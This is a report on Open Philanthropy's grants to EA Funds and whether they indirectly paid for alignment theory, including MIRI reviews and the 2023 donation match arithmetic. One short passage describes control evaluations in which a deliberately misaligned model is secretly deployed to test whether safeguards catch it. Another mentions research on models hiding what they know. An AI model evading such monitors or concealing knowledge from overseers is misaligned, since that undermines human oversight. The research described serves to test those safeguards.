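# Did Open Philanthropy fund alignment theory through the Long-Term Future Fund?

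## The two funders and the apparent division of labour

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation and one of the earliest large funders of research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures usually funds them. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This report uses the old name because the grants it discusses were all made before the change.

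EA Funds works on a much smaller scale. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. EA Funds collects donations and chooses who receives them, which grantmakers call regranting. Its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for work meant to protect humanity's long-run prospects, much of it on AI, and its EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for projects that help the effective altruism movement grow and function. When EA Funds announced in 2026 that the LTFF was closing, it reported that the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 a grant on average.

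In *Institutional Funding*, EA Funds names Open Philanthropy as its largest institutional donor. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and matched other donations to the fund two to one in 2023. So if the two funders did divide AI safety research between them, Open Philanthropy's money still helped fund both parts.

### Theory and empirical work

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems, including ones more capable than their designers, to try to do what the designers intended. *Alignment theory* is conceptual or mathematical research on this problem, done mainly without experiments on trained models. For example, theorists working on logical uncertainty try to define reasonable probabilities for mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. A reasoner with limited computing time cannot check every statement, but it may have to act on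 one it hasn't checked. Standard probability theory is little help because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even if nobody has found the proof. The theorists produce definitions and proofs, and they don't train neural networks to do so.

*Empirical alignment work* is safety research that trains, probes or tests actual AI models. For example, Redwood Research, a nonprofit, runs tests it calls control evaluations. The researchers take a plan for deploying a model safely, silently swap in a model they have deliberately made misaligned, and simulate the deployment to see whether the safeguards catch it before it causes a catastrophe. Such work requires models, computing power and engineers.

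Much theory comes from one or two people on a stipend, partly because a theorist needs little besides a salary. Much of this work also doesn't clearly belong in a university department, so it misses out on the usual academic grants. A 2023 index of technical safety agendas, whose lead writer signs as Gavin, lists one person with $33,200 working on how to stop a predictive AI system from steering the world to fit its predictions, and two people with $60,300 trying to define disempowerment formally. Some theory costs far more: Gavin puts the resources behind one scheme, which would have AI systems plan inside a formally verified model of the world, at very roughly £50 million, and names the British state among the funders.

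### What Open Philanthropy paid for directly

The apparent split is that from 2021 to 2023 Open Philanthropy gave its direct grants for technical safety research mainly to groups that experiment on trained models, while independent theorists drew on smaller funders, including the LTFF. This description would be wrong for earlier years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to full-time technical research in 2013, with a highly theoretical programme called Agent Foundations. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in unusual depth. MIRI submitted four papers and one unpublished result. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided the papers so that two of them read each one, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100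 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda "has little potential to decrease potential risks from advanced AI" compared with other directions it might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy judged the output to be roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

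It therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, and gave $500,000 instead. It gave that much partly because it did not fully trust its own verdict. Few people could judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not the research was going well, reviewers would probably be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI was likely to attract less money from traditional sources than most other research it could support, which is a reason to fund theory despite doubts about it.

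Open Philanthropy renewed its support for MIRI in October 2017 largely because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy still called itself "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research", but it found the case much stronger that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The sums grew with the next two grants, though Open Philanthropy stated no change of mind about theory. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), and again in its notice of the 2020 grant, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that a committee for effective altruism support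 had set the amount by pooling its members' judgments.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the other main case. Its theorists, including Christiano, study how to train a system to report what it knows even when it has an incentive to hide it. Open Philanthropy made two grants to ARC in 2022. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* (2022) gives the purpose as alignment research focused on techniques that developers could adopt in existing machine learning systems and scale up to future ones. Open Philanthropy had described ARC in much the same way when it made the first grant. This theory has a visible connection to deep learning, which the advisers had found lacking in Agent Foundations.

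| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Period | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | One year | Good Ventures |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 (with a November top-up) | Two years | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2022 | ARC | $265,000 | Not stated | Open Philanthropy |
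| November 2022 | ARC | $1,250,000 | Two years | Open Philanthropy |

The total is $16,121,250, and about nine-tenths of it dates from 2020 or before. The figure for the 2020 grant is open to doubt. Good Ventures lists that grant as $6,243,750 in its own *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020), perhaps because another donor paid the rest.

The total probably exceeds the funding that went to theory at these two organisations, because every grant in the table was for general support and neither recipient worked only on theory. MIRI (2016) announced that the first grant would support both Agent Foundations and a newer machine learning agenda, and ARC had a team of about 13 that tested what trained models could do. However, smaller grants to individual theorists or university groups would add to the sum.

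### The evidence for a split

The empirical side got comparable money much faster. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, posted by Asya Bergal (abergal 2021) on 28 October 2021, invited proposals for alignment projects "working with deep learning systems". Applicants could ask for up to $1 million over two years under four headings: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out what a network is computing) and truthful AI. None of the headings was for pure theory. Beckstead and Bergal explained what the call included by saying that it concerned "scenarios where advanced AI systems are built out of large neural networks", but they did not argue against funding other work. They added that their account of the risks might not represent Open Philanthropy as a whole.

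Open Philanthropy reported $14,459,002 in grants from this one round in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), and Good Ventures later listed $16,604,737 under the same title. The larger figure exceeds the total in the table above, which accumulated over more than six years. Good Ventures also lists a single grant of $5,300,000 to Redwood. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) reports a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022 to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which combines technical research with building up the field.

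Gavin's index comes closer than the grant lists to showing who paid for which agenda. Its sixteen theory entries cover complete alignment schemes, the nature of agency, corrigibility (whether a powerful system would go on accepting correction) and how AI systems represent the world. Five list no funder, and none of the other eleven lists Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund, three other funders of AI safety work, appear twice each. The LTFF appears once, in an entry for research on what "optimisation" means. The index lists Open Philanthropy instead beside Redwood, CAIS and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

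That is fair evidence that Open Philanthropy was not paying theorists directly in 2023, and rather thin evidence that the LTFF was the one paying them. The fund's own records are a better place to look. The index also has weaknesses that bear on the split itself:

- Gavin left the funder of ARC's theory work blank, although Open Philanthropy had given ARC $1.5 million the year before.
- Gavin names MIRI as a funder of Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of learning agents, and some of MIRI's money had come from Open Philanthropy. An index of this sort captures the last hand the money passed through.
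- CHAI's aim of "provably beneficial systems" is partly a mathematical one. Gavin files its work under control and not under theory, and puts its resources at $12.2 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy. Anyone who files it under theory will find the split a good deal fainter.

Gavin warned readers to expect more than ten inaccurate claims, and the follow-up, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, says that showing what funders have already paid for "proves to be hard".

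People close to the LTFF have also described a division of labour, but by grant size and project stage. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* presents the fund as a remedy for several problems, including other funders' large minimum grants. EA Funds described the LTFF's niche as early-stage, small and speculative projects, and noted that many institutional funders do not make grants as small as $25,000. EA Funds also lists limited grantmaking capacity among the reasons an institution might give through it.

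A division by grant size would also look like a division by subject. If theorists mostly work alone and ask for $40,000, a funder that seldom makes small grants will seldom fund theorists, whatever it thinks of theory. Open Philanthropy did have doubts about one theoretical programme, but the 2016 review that records them does not show that they, rather than the small size of the grants, kept theorists off its list in 2023.

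### Three readings of the same money

Did Open Philanthropy's money for the LTFF amount to a way of funding alignment theory? There are three possible answers.

*Delegation* means letting someone else decide what to fund to get a kind of work done, knowing that they are likely to fund it. If this is what happened, Open Philanthropy wanted some theory to exist and left the choice of theorists to the LTFF. *Abstention* means deciding not to support a kind of work, either directly or through others. Open Philanthropy would then have tried to stop the LTFF from spending its money on theorists, for instance by restricting its grants. *Incidental funding* is support that reaches a kind of work through an intermediary, although the donor neither sought nor avoided it. In that case, Open Philanthropy would have backed the LTFF for other reasons, and some of the money would have gone to theory.

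Open Philanthropy has publicly delegated grantmaking in other cases. Its 2022 Regranting Challenge awarded $150 million to other funders, including the Gates Foundation, to make grants where, in Coefficient Giving's words, "they had greater expertise". The post containing that description gives examples of regranting in fields such as global health, biosecurity and animal welfare. It doesn't include the LTFF, but the list is short and the post is addressed to prospective donors, so this is weak evidence either way.

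The reader can get to an answer in five steps:

1. Add up Open Philanthropy's grants to EA Funds, and separate the money for the LTFF from the money for the EAIF.
2. Work through the matching offer of 2023, to see how much Open Philanthropy paid and what other donors had to do to release it.
3. Go through the LTFF's published grants and pick out the ones for theory.
4. Choose a rule for crediting those grants to Open Philanthropy. It might get a share in proportion to its part of the fund's income, or only the grants that would not have happened without it.
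5. Look for signs of intent: what Open Philanthropy's staff knew about the LTFF's taste for theory, whether they restricted the money, and what they did once the match was over.

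## Counting Open Philanthropy's grants to EA Funds

Open Philanthropy made at least eight awards to EA Funds between October 2021 and January 2025, totaling $25,933,513. The six largest account for about $24.9 million, and the other two are easy to miss.

| Award date | Amount | Stated purpose | Fund named |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $500,000 | Regranting | EAIF |
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 | Regranting over two years | LTFF and EAIF |
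| August 2022 | $573,000 | Operating expenses | None |
| September 2022 | $4,929,000 | Regranting | EAIF |
| February 2023 | $3,150,000 | Regranting, with $150,000 for operating expenses | LTFF and EAIF |
| May 2023 | $3,370,000 | Regranting and operating expenses | LTFF and EAIF |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | Regranting and operating expenses | LTFF and EAIF |
| January 2025 | $602,000 | Operating expenses | None |

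The 2021 grant is hard to find because it went to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that EA Funds grew out of. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* gives the amount. The date comes from a page of the same title on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that lists Coefficient Giving's grants. In April 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* showed six grants to EA Funds besides the February 2022 one. The table also has six awards after February 2022, so Open Philanthropy probably made no new grant to EA Funds after January 2025.

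Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* says the 2025 award follows "November 2022 support", but no award from that month has turned up. The phrase may refer to the operating grant that Good Ventures elsewhere dates to August 2022. If it refers to a separate operating grant, the total above is too low, but the LTFF had no additional money for grants.

A repeat of this count should use only one funder's list. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both publish these grants, one as the adviser and the other as the payer, so adding the two lists together doubles the total. A tally of AI safety funding that adds Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF's also double-counts money, because a dollar that Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF in 2022, and that the LTFF then gave to a researcher, appears in both sets of grants.

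### Money for the other fund and for overheads

The LTFF received much less than $25.9 million. Two awards, worth $5,429,000 in total, went to the EAIF alone, and Open Philanthropy intended the larger one for community building. The EAIF did sometimes pay for AI safety. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) mentions $50,000 for computing infrastructure for safety researchers' experiments. (Linch and calebp are the forum handles of Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, who then worked for EA Funds.) But that grant supported empirical work, and counting EAIF money as LTFF money would add millions of dollars meant for community building to the budget from which the LTFF paid theorists.

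According to Good Ventures, another $1,175,000 was for operating expenses only, as was $150,000 of the February 2023 award. Open Philanthropy said the 2022 operating grant was mostly for the salaries of staff who worked on technology and grant logistics. None of this money reached a researcher, so it doesn't count as research funding. *EA Funds organisational update* (Parikh and Zabel, 2023) states that Open Philanthropy had covered the whole operations budget over the previous year, and Parikh put that budget at about $700,000 for all four of EA Funds' funds. This helped the LTFF's grantees indirectly, because donations from the public could go entirely to them. Linch and calebp thought that a fair contribution from the LTFF's donors would be about $400,000 a year.

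That leaves $19,179,513 in awards that name both funds. A little of this also went to operations, because Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* and its counterpart for December mention operating expenses without giving a figure. The amount can't be very large, since the operations budget was about $700,000 a year. The bigger problem is that neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures says how much of each joint award went to each fund, and EA Funds' charts of donations and payouts by fund don't break them down by donor. The split has to be inferred from what the LTFF's managers wrote at the time.

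### The LTFF's income in 2022

The 45% figure for 2022 comes from *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In August 2023, Linch and calebp put the share at 40% for the LTFF and 84% for the EAIF, and reported 2022 donations of $7.4 million to the LTFF and $10 million to the EAIF.

Those two totals must include Open Philanthropy's money. If the EAIF's $10 million came only from other donors, who provided 16% of its funding, Open Philanthropy would have given the EAIF more than $50 million in one year, twice the combined value of all the awards in the table. So Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF 40% to 45% of its $7.4 million in 2022, or roughly $3.0 million to $3.3 million.

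The LTFF's managers, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reported in *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* that the fund had received large grants at the end of 2021 from Open Philanthropy ($2,583,000) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1,417,000). No separate Open Philanthropy award matches the $2,583,000. It is probably the LTFF's part of the $7,783,000 award, which Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* dates to February 2022, perhaps because the paperwork came after the decision.

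The arithmetic supports this. Subtracting $2,583,000 from $7,783,000 leaves exactly $5,200,000, a natural sum to award the EAIF. The LTFF's two grants also total exactly $4,000,000, so the fund may have been looking for that amount, with Open Philanthropy supplying whatever the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not. The description of the award as "two grants" isn't further evidence that each fund received one, because Good Ventures also describes the 2025 award as two grants, and that award was for operating expenses alone.

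The percentages fit less well. $2,583,000 is about 35% of $7.4 million, nearly $400,000 short of the LTFF's 40% and about $750,000 short of its 45%. The fund may have counted part of the operating grant as income, or it may have received more of the February award than the end-of-2021 figure suggests.

The EAIF's share limits how much the LTFF could have received. If Open Philanthropy supplied 84% of $10 million, the EAIF received $8.4 million from it in 2022. The September award provided $4,929,000 of that, so roughly $3.5 million probably came from the February award. That would leave at most about $4.3 million for the LTFF. These figures also suggest that the EAIF had not received all of its supposed $5.2 million by the end of 2022, which would be unsurprising for a two-year award.

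Annual comparisons depend on how two-year awards are divided between years. Counting the whole February award in 2022 gives $12.7 million for regranting that year, while splitting it evenly over two years gives $8.8 million. The funds' percentages imply between $11.4 million and $11.7 million, so most of the award, but not all of it, seems to have arrived in the first year.

The 45% is also a share of the LTFF's income, and the fund spent more than its income in 2022. Linch and calebp put its payments that year at $12 million, while Parikh, answering a question about overheads, said it made about $10 million in grants. Either way, the LTFF must have drawn on money from earlier years. Open Philanthropy's $3.0 million to $3.3 million would have paid for between a quarter and a third of the year's grants, or more if some of the older money also came from Open Philanthropy. Applying the 45% to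 the $12 million would give $5.4 million, which is more than the fund can have received from the February award.

### The 2023 awards and the LTFF's total

The December 2023 award is the easiest of the later ones to divide between the funds. Open Philanthropy had capped its 2023 match at $3.5 million for each fund. According to an update posted on 21 December beneath Parikh and Zabel's announcement, the LTFF had used up its $3.5 million and the EAIF stood at $1.3 million, for a total of $4.8 million. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* lists an award of $5,026,513, some of it for operating expenses, which could plausibly account for the extra $227,000 or so. The award was therefore very likely the matching money, with $3.5 million of it for the LTFF.

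There is no similar clue to how Open Philanthropy's awards of February and May 2023 were divided. Together they provided up to $6.37 million for regranting. The LTFF needed money that spring. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it was spending about $1 million a month from March to May, and Parikh estimated its ordinary donations at only about $120,000 a month. Open Philanthropy's money may have covered much of the difference, but the fund may also have drawn on its reserves, which were down to $992,870 by 3 July. It is safest to leave the division of the two awards open.

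| Joint award | Least the LTFF is likely to have received | Most the LTFF is likely to have received |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $2.6 million | $4.3 million |
| February 2023 | Above zero | $3.0 million |
| May 2023 | Above zero | $3.4 million |
| December 2023 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Total | $6.1 million | $14.2 million |

These estimates depend on matching the LTFF's statements to the right awards. If the two awards from early 2023 were divided evenly, the total would be between $9 million and $11 million. That seems a reasonable working figure, though there is no evidence that they were divided evenly.

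Open Philanthropy's regranting money equaled between 17% and 41% of the nearly $35 million that the LTFF gave away in its lifetime, and less than a third using the working figure. The unadjusted $25.9 million is 74% of the same amount, which would wrongly suggest that Open Philanthropy funded most of the LTFF's spending.

The first published Open Philanthropy award that names the LTFF is from February 2022, though the fund dated the money to the end of 2021. As far as these records show, other donors paid for everything the LTFF funded in its first four years.

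### Who else paid

Donors other than Open Philanthropy supplied a little over $4 million of the LTFF's $7.4 million in 2022. The LTFF's managers named only a few of the large gifts in these years. *July 2021: Long-Term Future Fund Grants* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues) reported $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The $1,417,000 at the end of the year came from that fund's grant round for the second half of 2021. The two gifts total $2,092,000, not far below the $2,583,000 that the LTFF reported from Open Philanthropy.

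The rest included donations from individuals, which increasingly fell short of what the fund needed. The LTFF had approached large institutions in the second half of 2021 so that it could make every grant it thought good enough. Bergal, who chaired the fund, guessed then that it would rely mainly on larger funders in future. By 2023 donations had fallen, which Parikh attributed partly to the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrency. At $120,000 a month, ordinary donors would have provided about $1.4 million a year to a fund that wanted to spend $12 million.

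By 13 September 2023, about two weeks after a public appeal, the LTFF had received or been firmly promised about $1.1 million from other donors, according to Linch and calebp's page. The fund had used up the whole match by December, which took at least $1.75 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's income may still have been higher in 2023 than in 2022, since the match came on top of two joint awards earlier in the year. EA Funds has not published the fund's 2023 income by donor, so the 45% figure cannot be assumed to hold from one year to the next.

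### The programme behind the awards

Open Philanthropy divided its grantmaking into focus areas. Its main one for AI safety was Potential Risks from Advanced AI. The grants to EA Funds came from a different focus area, whose purpose Open Philanthropy described in its account of the February 2022 grant as "growing the community of people working to improve the long-run future". Claire Zabel, who investigated the 2021 grant to the EAIF, was Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for this community growth work by 2023.

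Open Philanthropy later renamed the programme Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, and the December 2023 award appears under that heading in its grants list. The 2025 operating grant appears under the same heading in a later version of the list, where a grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends is under Potential Risks from Advanced AI.

Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy label the same grants differently, which can give the false impression that the purpose of the money changed. For the February 2023 award of $3,150,000, Good Ventures lists the focus area as growing and empowering the effective altruism community, while Open Philanthropy refers to people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk. Good Ventures also files the 2022 operating grant under Effective Giving and Careers, a heading that Open Philanthropy used for another programme.

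The stated purposes are just as general. Good Ventures describes the February 2022 award as support for projects that would give effective altruism work better access to "talent, capital, and knowledge". Open Philanthropy had used almost the same sentence for its 2021 grant to the EAIF, and the wording fits that fund better than the LTFF. From 2023 the descriptions distinguish the two funds, giving the LTFF's purpose as supporting projects "aimed at improving the long-term future". None of the eight descriptions mentions AI, so someone searching Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety can easily miss all the money it gave the LTFF.

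## How the 2023 matching offer worked

On 2 August 2023 Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF and the EAIF with a promise to match other people's donations. For the next six months it would add $2 for every $1 donated to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. A $1,000 gift to the LTFF would bring the fund $3,000, and the matching money would run out once donors had given $1.75 million to that fund. Open Philanthropy promised nothing after the six months, but EA Funds told donors that Open Philanthropy might match again, plausibly at a lower rate, once the funds had more time to find other backers.

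The offer held only if the two funds kept operating broadly as before. EA Funds mentioned "several conditions" without listing them, and said it expected to meet them and would warn donors if that changed. The conditions look like a safeguard against a sudden change of direction. They can't have covered who ran the funds, since both chairs were about to step down as part of the same changes. If the LTFF kept to its usual mix of grants, any theory grants in that mix would have qualified.

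### Which donations counted

Open Philanthropy would not match gifts from a funder that gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year. It also excluded any funder that seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruism, longtermist causes and the reduction of existential risk. The funds could still accept gifts from these funders. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained that matching those gifts might make the funds more dependent on existing major donors.

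The $5 million test probably made no difference. In 2022 all the donors other than Open Philanthropy had together given the two funds only about $6 million, so a single donor was unlikely to reach $5 million. The $20 million test did matter, because it almost certainly excluded Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn reported $22 million in grants for 2021 in *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview*, and his total for 2023 was $44 million. Open Philanthropy did not name him, and the word "seem" left it some room for judgment, but it would have been hard to exempt an AI safety funder who gave that much.

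Excluding him meant that the LTFF had to find the $1.75 million elsewhere. If the $1,417,000 it received through the Survival and Flourishing Fund at the end of 2021 had qualified under the 2023 terms, it would have brought in about $2.8 million in matching funds, or four-fifths of the cap. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) described the offer as a match for "small donors", which is too narrow, since someone giving $500,000 would normally have qualified.

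### The LTFF's sums

At $1 million a month, the LTFF would spend $6 million during the six-month offer. The match would turn the expected $120,000 a month in donations into $360,000, leaving the fund $640,000 a month short, or $3.84 million in total. Because Open Philanthropy would add two dollars to each new dollar donated, EA Funds in effect divided the shortfall by three and concluded that an extra $1.27 million in donations would close the gap.

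The division doesn't account for the cap on Open Philanthropy's match. Donors were already expected to give $720,000 over six months, so another $1.27 million would have brought their total to $1.99 million. Matching all of that would have cost Open Philanthropy $3.98 million, about $480,000 more than it had offered. With the cap, the LTFF would have ended up with roughly $5.5 million.

The correct calculation first subtracts the full $3.5 million from the $6 million, which leaves $2.5 million for donors to supply. That is $1.78 million more than the fund expected from them. EA Funds used the same shortcut for the EAIF, where it gave the right answer because the EAIF's target needed only about $3.2 million in matching.

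At the end of August Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), revised the figures to allow for the cap and asked for about $2 million beyond the expected donations. His figure was higher than $1.78 million because he had also raised the target to $6.2 million, so that the LTFF's donors would cover $200,000 of EA Funds' running costs. He was asking for $700,000 more than in the appeal a month earlier, mostly because he had corrected the calculation, not because the LTFF's needs had grown.

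| Case | Donations | Match | Total for the LTFF | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations as expected | $0.72 million | $1.44 million | $2.16 million | 67% |
| Donors just fill the match | $1.75 million | $3.5 million | $5.25 million | 67% |
| The announcement's extra $1.27 million | $1.99 million | $3.5 million | $5.49 million | 64% |
| Original target met | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $6.0 million | 58% |
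| August target met | $2.7 million | $3.5 million | $6.2 million | 56% |

These totals leave out money from excluded donors and anything the fund had in reserve.

### What the match paid out

By 13 September, the LTFF had raised $1.1 million, which the match brought to $3.3 million. Zhang estimated that this would let the fund spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half of what it wanted. Donors took another three months to give the remaining $650,000 needed to fill the match. On 21 December, about six weeks before the offer ended, Zhang announced that they had done so. The public tally still stood at $3.34 million, but donations not yet included were enough to cover the rest.

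The EAIF did much worse. Its donors had given about $500,000 by mid-September. By 21 December its match had reached $1.3 million, which implies total donations of only about $650,000. Zhang did not expect the fund to reach the cap.

Open Philanthropy doesn't mention matching in its description of the December 2023 award, so the link between the award and the match money is still only an inference from the similar sums. Tax records strengthen that inference. Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc*, a page compiled from American tax filings, lists a payment of $4,842,545 from Good Ventures for the EAIF and the LTFF under the year 2024. (Effective Ventures was the legal home of EA Funds.) Subtracting $3.5 million for the LTFF leaves $1,342,545, very close to the EAIF's $1.3 million. Such a precise amount would be odd for a fixed grant but is what one would expect from matching individual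 donations.

The remaining $183,968 of the $5,026,513 award was presumably for operating expenses. The date also fits, because Good Ventures Foundation's financial year runs from July to June, according to its tax return, so a payment made in the winter of 2023–24 would fall in the year ending in June 2024.

### A larger share from Open Philanthropy

If the LTFF received $1.75 million in matched donations and $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, then Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the matched pool. In 2022, it had supplied 40% to 45% of the fund's income. It also gave the LTFF more through six months of matching than in all of 2022, when it seems to have given $3.0 million to $3.3 million. This is odd because the arrangement was meant to make the fund more independent.

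A donor that adds *r* dollars to each dollar from other people supplies *r*/(1 + *r*) of the combined total, so at 2:1 Open Philanthropy's share was two-thirds, however much others gave. To keep its share at or below 45%, Open Philanthropy would have had to offer no more than about 82 cents per dollar. One reader of the announcement suggested 50 cents, which would have reduced the share to a third. But on the same $1.75 million of donations, Open Philanthropy would then have given the LTFF $875,000 instead of $3.5 million, when the fund was already delaying grants it wanted to make.

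Unmatched donations could have lowered Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's income. But for $3.5 million to be only 45% of that income over the six months, other donors would have had to give nearly $4.3 million, well above even the August target of $2.7 million. So the LTFF could have met every fundraising goal it set and still relied on Open Philanthropy more than in 2022.

The ratio makes more sense for the EAIF, which had received 84% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy, so a two-thirds share was a reduction. Open Philanthropy offered both funds the same terms, although they had relied on it to very different degrees.

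The match did affect independence in another sense. Under a fixed grant, Open Philanthropy's staff decided how much to give the LTFF. Under the match, they set the ratio, the cap, the deadline and the list of excluded donors, and other donors then decided how much of the $3.5 million the fund would get. The LTFF's managers chose the recipients in both cases. Someone who gave $1,000 because they admired the fund's grants to theorists also moved $2,000 of Open Philanthropy's money into the LTFF, but neither the donor nor Open Philanthropy could direct any of the $3,000 to theory.

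The arrangement made the LTFF more exposed to its other donors, too. Below the cap, a supporter who withdrew $10,000 cost the fund $30,000.

### Did the match add money?

A match adds to a fund's income only if the matching donor would otherwise have kept the money or spent it elsewhere. Fixed grants can instead lead a fund's main backer to give less when other donors give more. Suppose a fund needs $6 million and the backer tops up whatever other donors provide. If the others give $2 million, the backer pays $4 million, and if they give $3 million, it pays $3 million. The fund gets $6 million either way, and the others' extra $1 million frees that much for the backer's other projects. Zhang and Parikh thought something like this could have happened under the old arrangement, and presented the match as a way to make it less likely.

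Zhang was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy would not have given the matching money to the LTFF without the public donations, as he wrote on the fund's page at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. He had an interest in donors believing this, but what happened to the EAIF supports him. If the December payment was the match, Open Philanthropy paid that fund about $1.34 million and kept the other $2.16 million. It doesn't seem to have made up the difference, since its only later award to EA Funds in the published lists was for operating expenses. It might have done so if it had intended to give each fund $3.5 million regardless of public donations.

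As a group, the LTFF's donors probably did bring the fund $3.5 million that it would not otherwise have had, but because the match was capped, the same can't be said of each donor individually. Donors reached the LTFF's cap six weeks before the deadline, and the fund kept asking for money. If someone who gave $1,000 in September had kept it, a gift from someone else in late December or January would probably have released the same $2,000 in matching money. The LTFF would then have lost only $1,000, though it might have had to wait for the $2,000. The EAIF never came close to the cap while its progress was being reported, so a missing $1,000 there would have cost the fund the full $3,000.

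Donors in August 2023 could not know which fund would reach its cap. In the comments below the appeal by Linch and calebp, Zhang pointed out that a gift would be worth less if other people were going to cover much of the gap anyway. Parikh guessed there that $100 given at once was as useful to the funds as $140 in three months or about $350 in six months, after the matching had ended. Most of the $350 comes from the match, which turns $100 given in time into $300. He called these numbers a gut impression, but they show that he expected late donations to lose the matching money.

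Another commenter, TylerMaule, offered to donate to the LTFF straight away if EA Funds sent 120% of the sum to its Animal Welfare Fund in December. This would in effect have been a loan to the LTFF at 20% interest, repaid to another charity fund. If Open Philanthropy had matched the loan, the LTFF would have kept $2 for every $1 it borrowed, so the match would have paid out without a lasting gift from the donor. TylerMaule saw this problem himself and suggested leaving his donation out of the match. Zhang liked having the option but hoped that ordinary donations would make it unnecessary.

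Even an ordinary donation may only have moved money from one AI safety funder to another. Evan Hubinger, a former LTFF manager, had a budget to give away through Manifund and committed most of what remained to the LTFF. He worried that this "sort of defeats the purpose of regranting", but thought the LTFF's shortage of money justified it. His gift left less of his budget for other projects on Manifund.

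### The cost to Open Philanthropy's other grants

Zabel wrote in the announcement that Open Philanthropy's matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other projects in its longtermist portfolio. A $1,000 donation could therefore add $3,000 to the LTFF while adding only $1,000 to longtermist projects as a whole. Whether the extra $2,000 did any good depends on how the LTFF's grants compare with those Open Philanthropy would have made instead.

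Zhang calculated how much the match adds to a donation. Let *v* be the value of a dollar in Open Philanthropy's other longtermist grants, where a dollar at the LTFF is worth 1. A matched donation of $1 is then worth 1 + 2(1 − *v*), because it adds the donor's own dollar and moves two more from a use worth *v* to a use worth 1. The donation is worth 1.2 times its face value if *v* is 0.9, and 2.8 times if *v* is 0.1. If *v* is 1, the match adds nothing. If *v* is above 1.5, the donation does net harm, because moving the two dollars loses more value than the donor's own dollar adds.

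Before Zhang gave his examples, a commenter, MichaelStJules, had already asked what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Parikh said he didn't have a good sense of that, but that Open Philanthropy's earlier grants and its decision to offer a match were some evidence that it thought its alternatives were worse. Zhang replied that what mattered was the size of the difference.

MichaelStJules doubted that there was a difference in the LTFF's favour. Open Philanthropy had recently raised its standard for longtermist grants, and about half of its earlier ones would no longer have met it. He suggested that the LTFF might not meet the new standard either, in which case the match could be a final grant, like the large one Open Philanthropy made when it spun off its criminal justice reform work. Open Philanthropy might also prefer to choose grants itself, and it would have more staff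 time for that once its employees had stopped chairing the two funds. He admitted that he knew little about the specifics.

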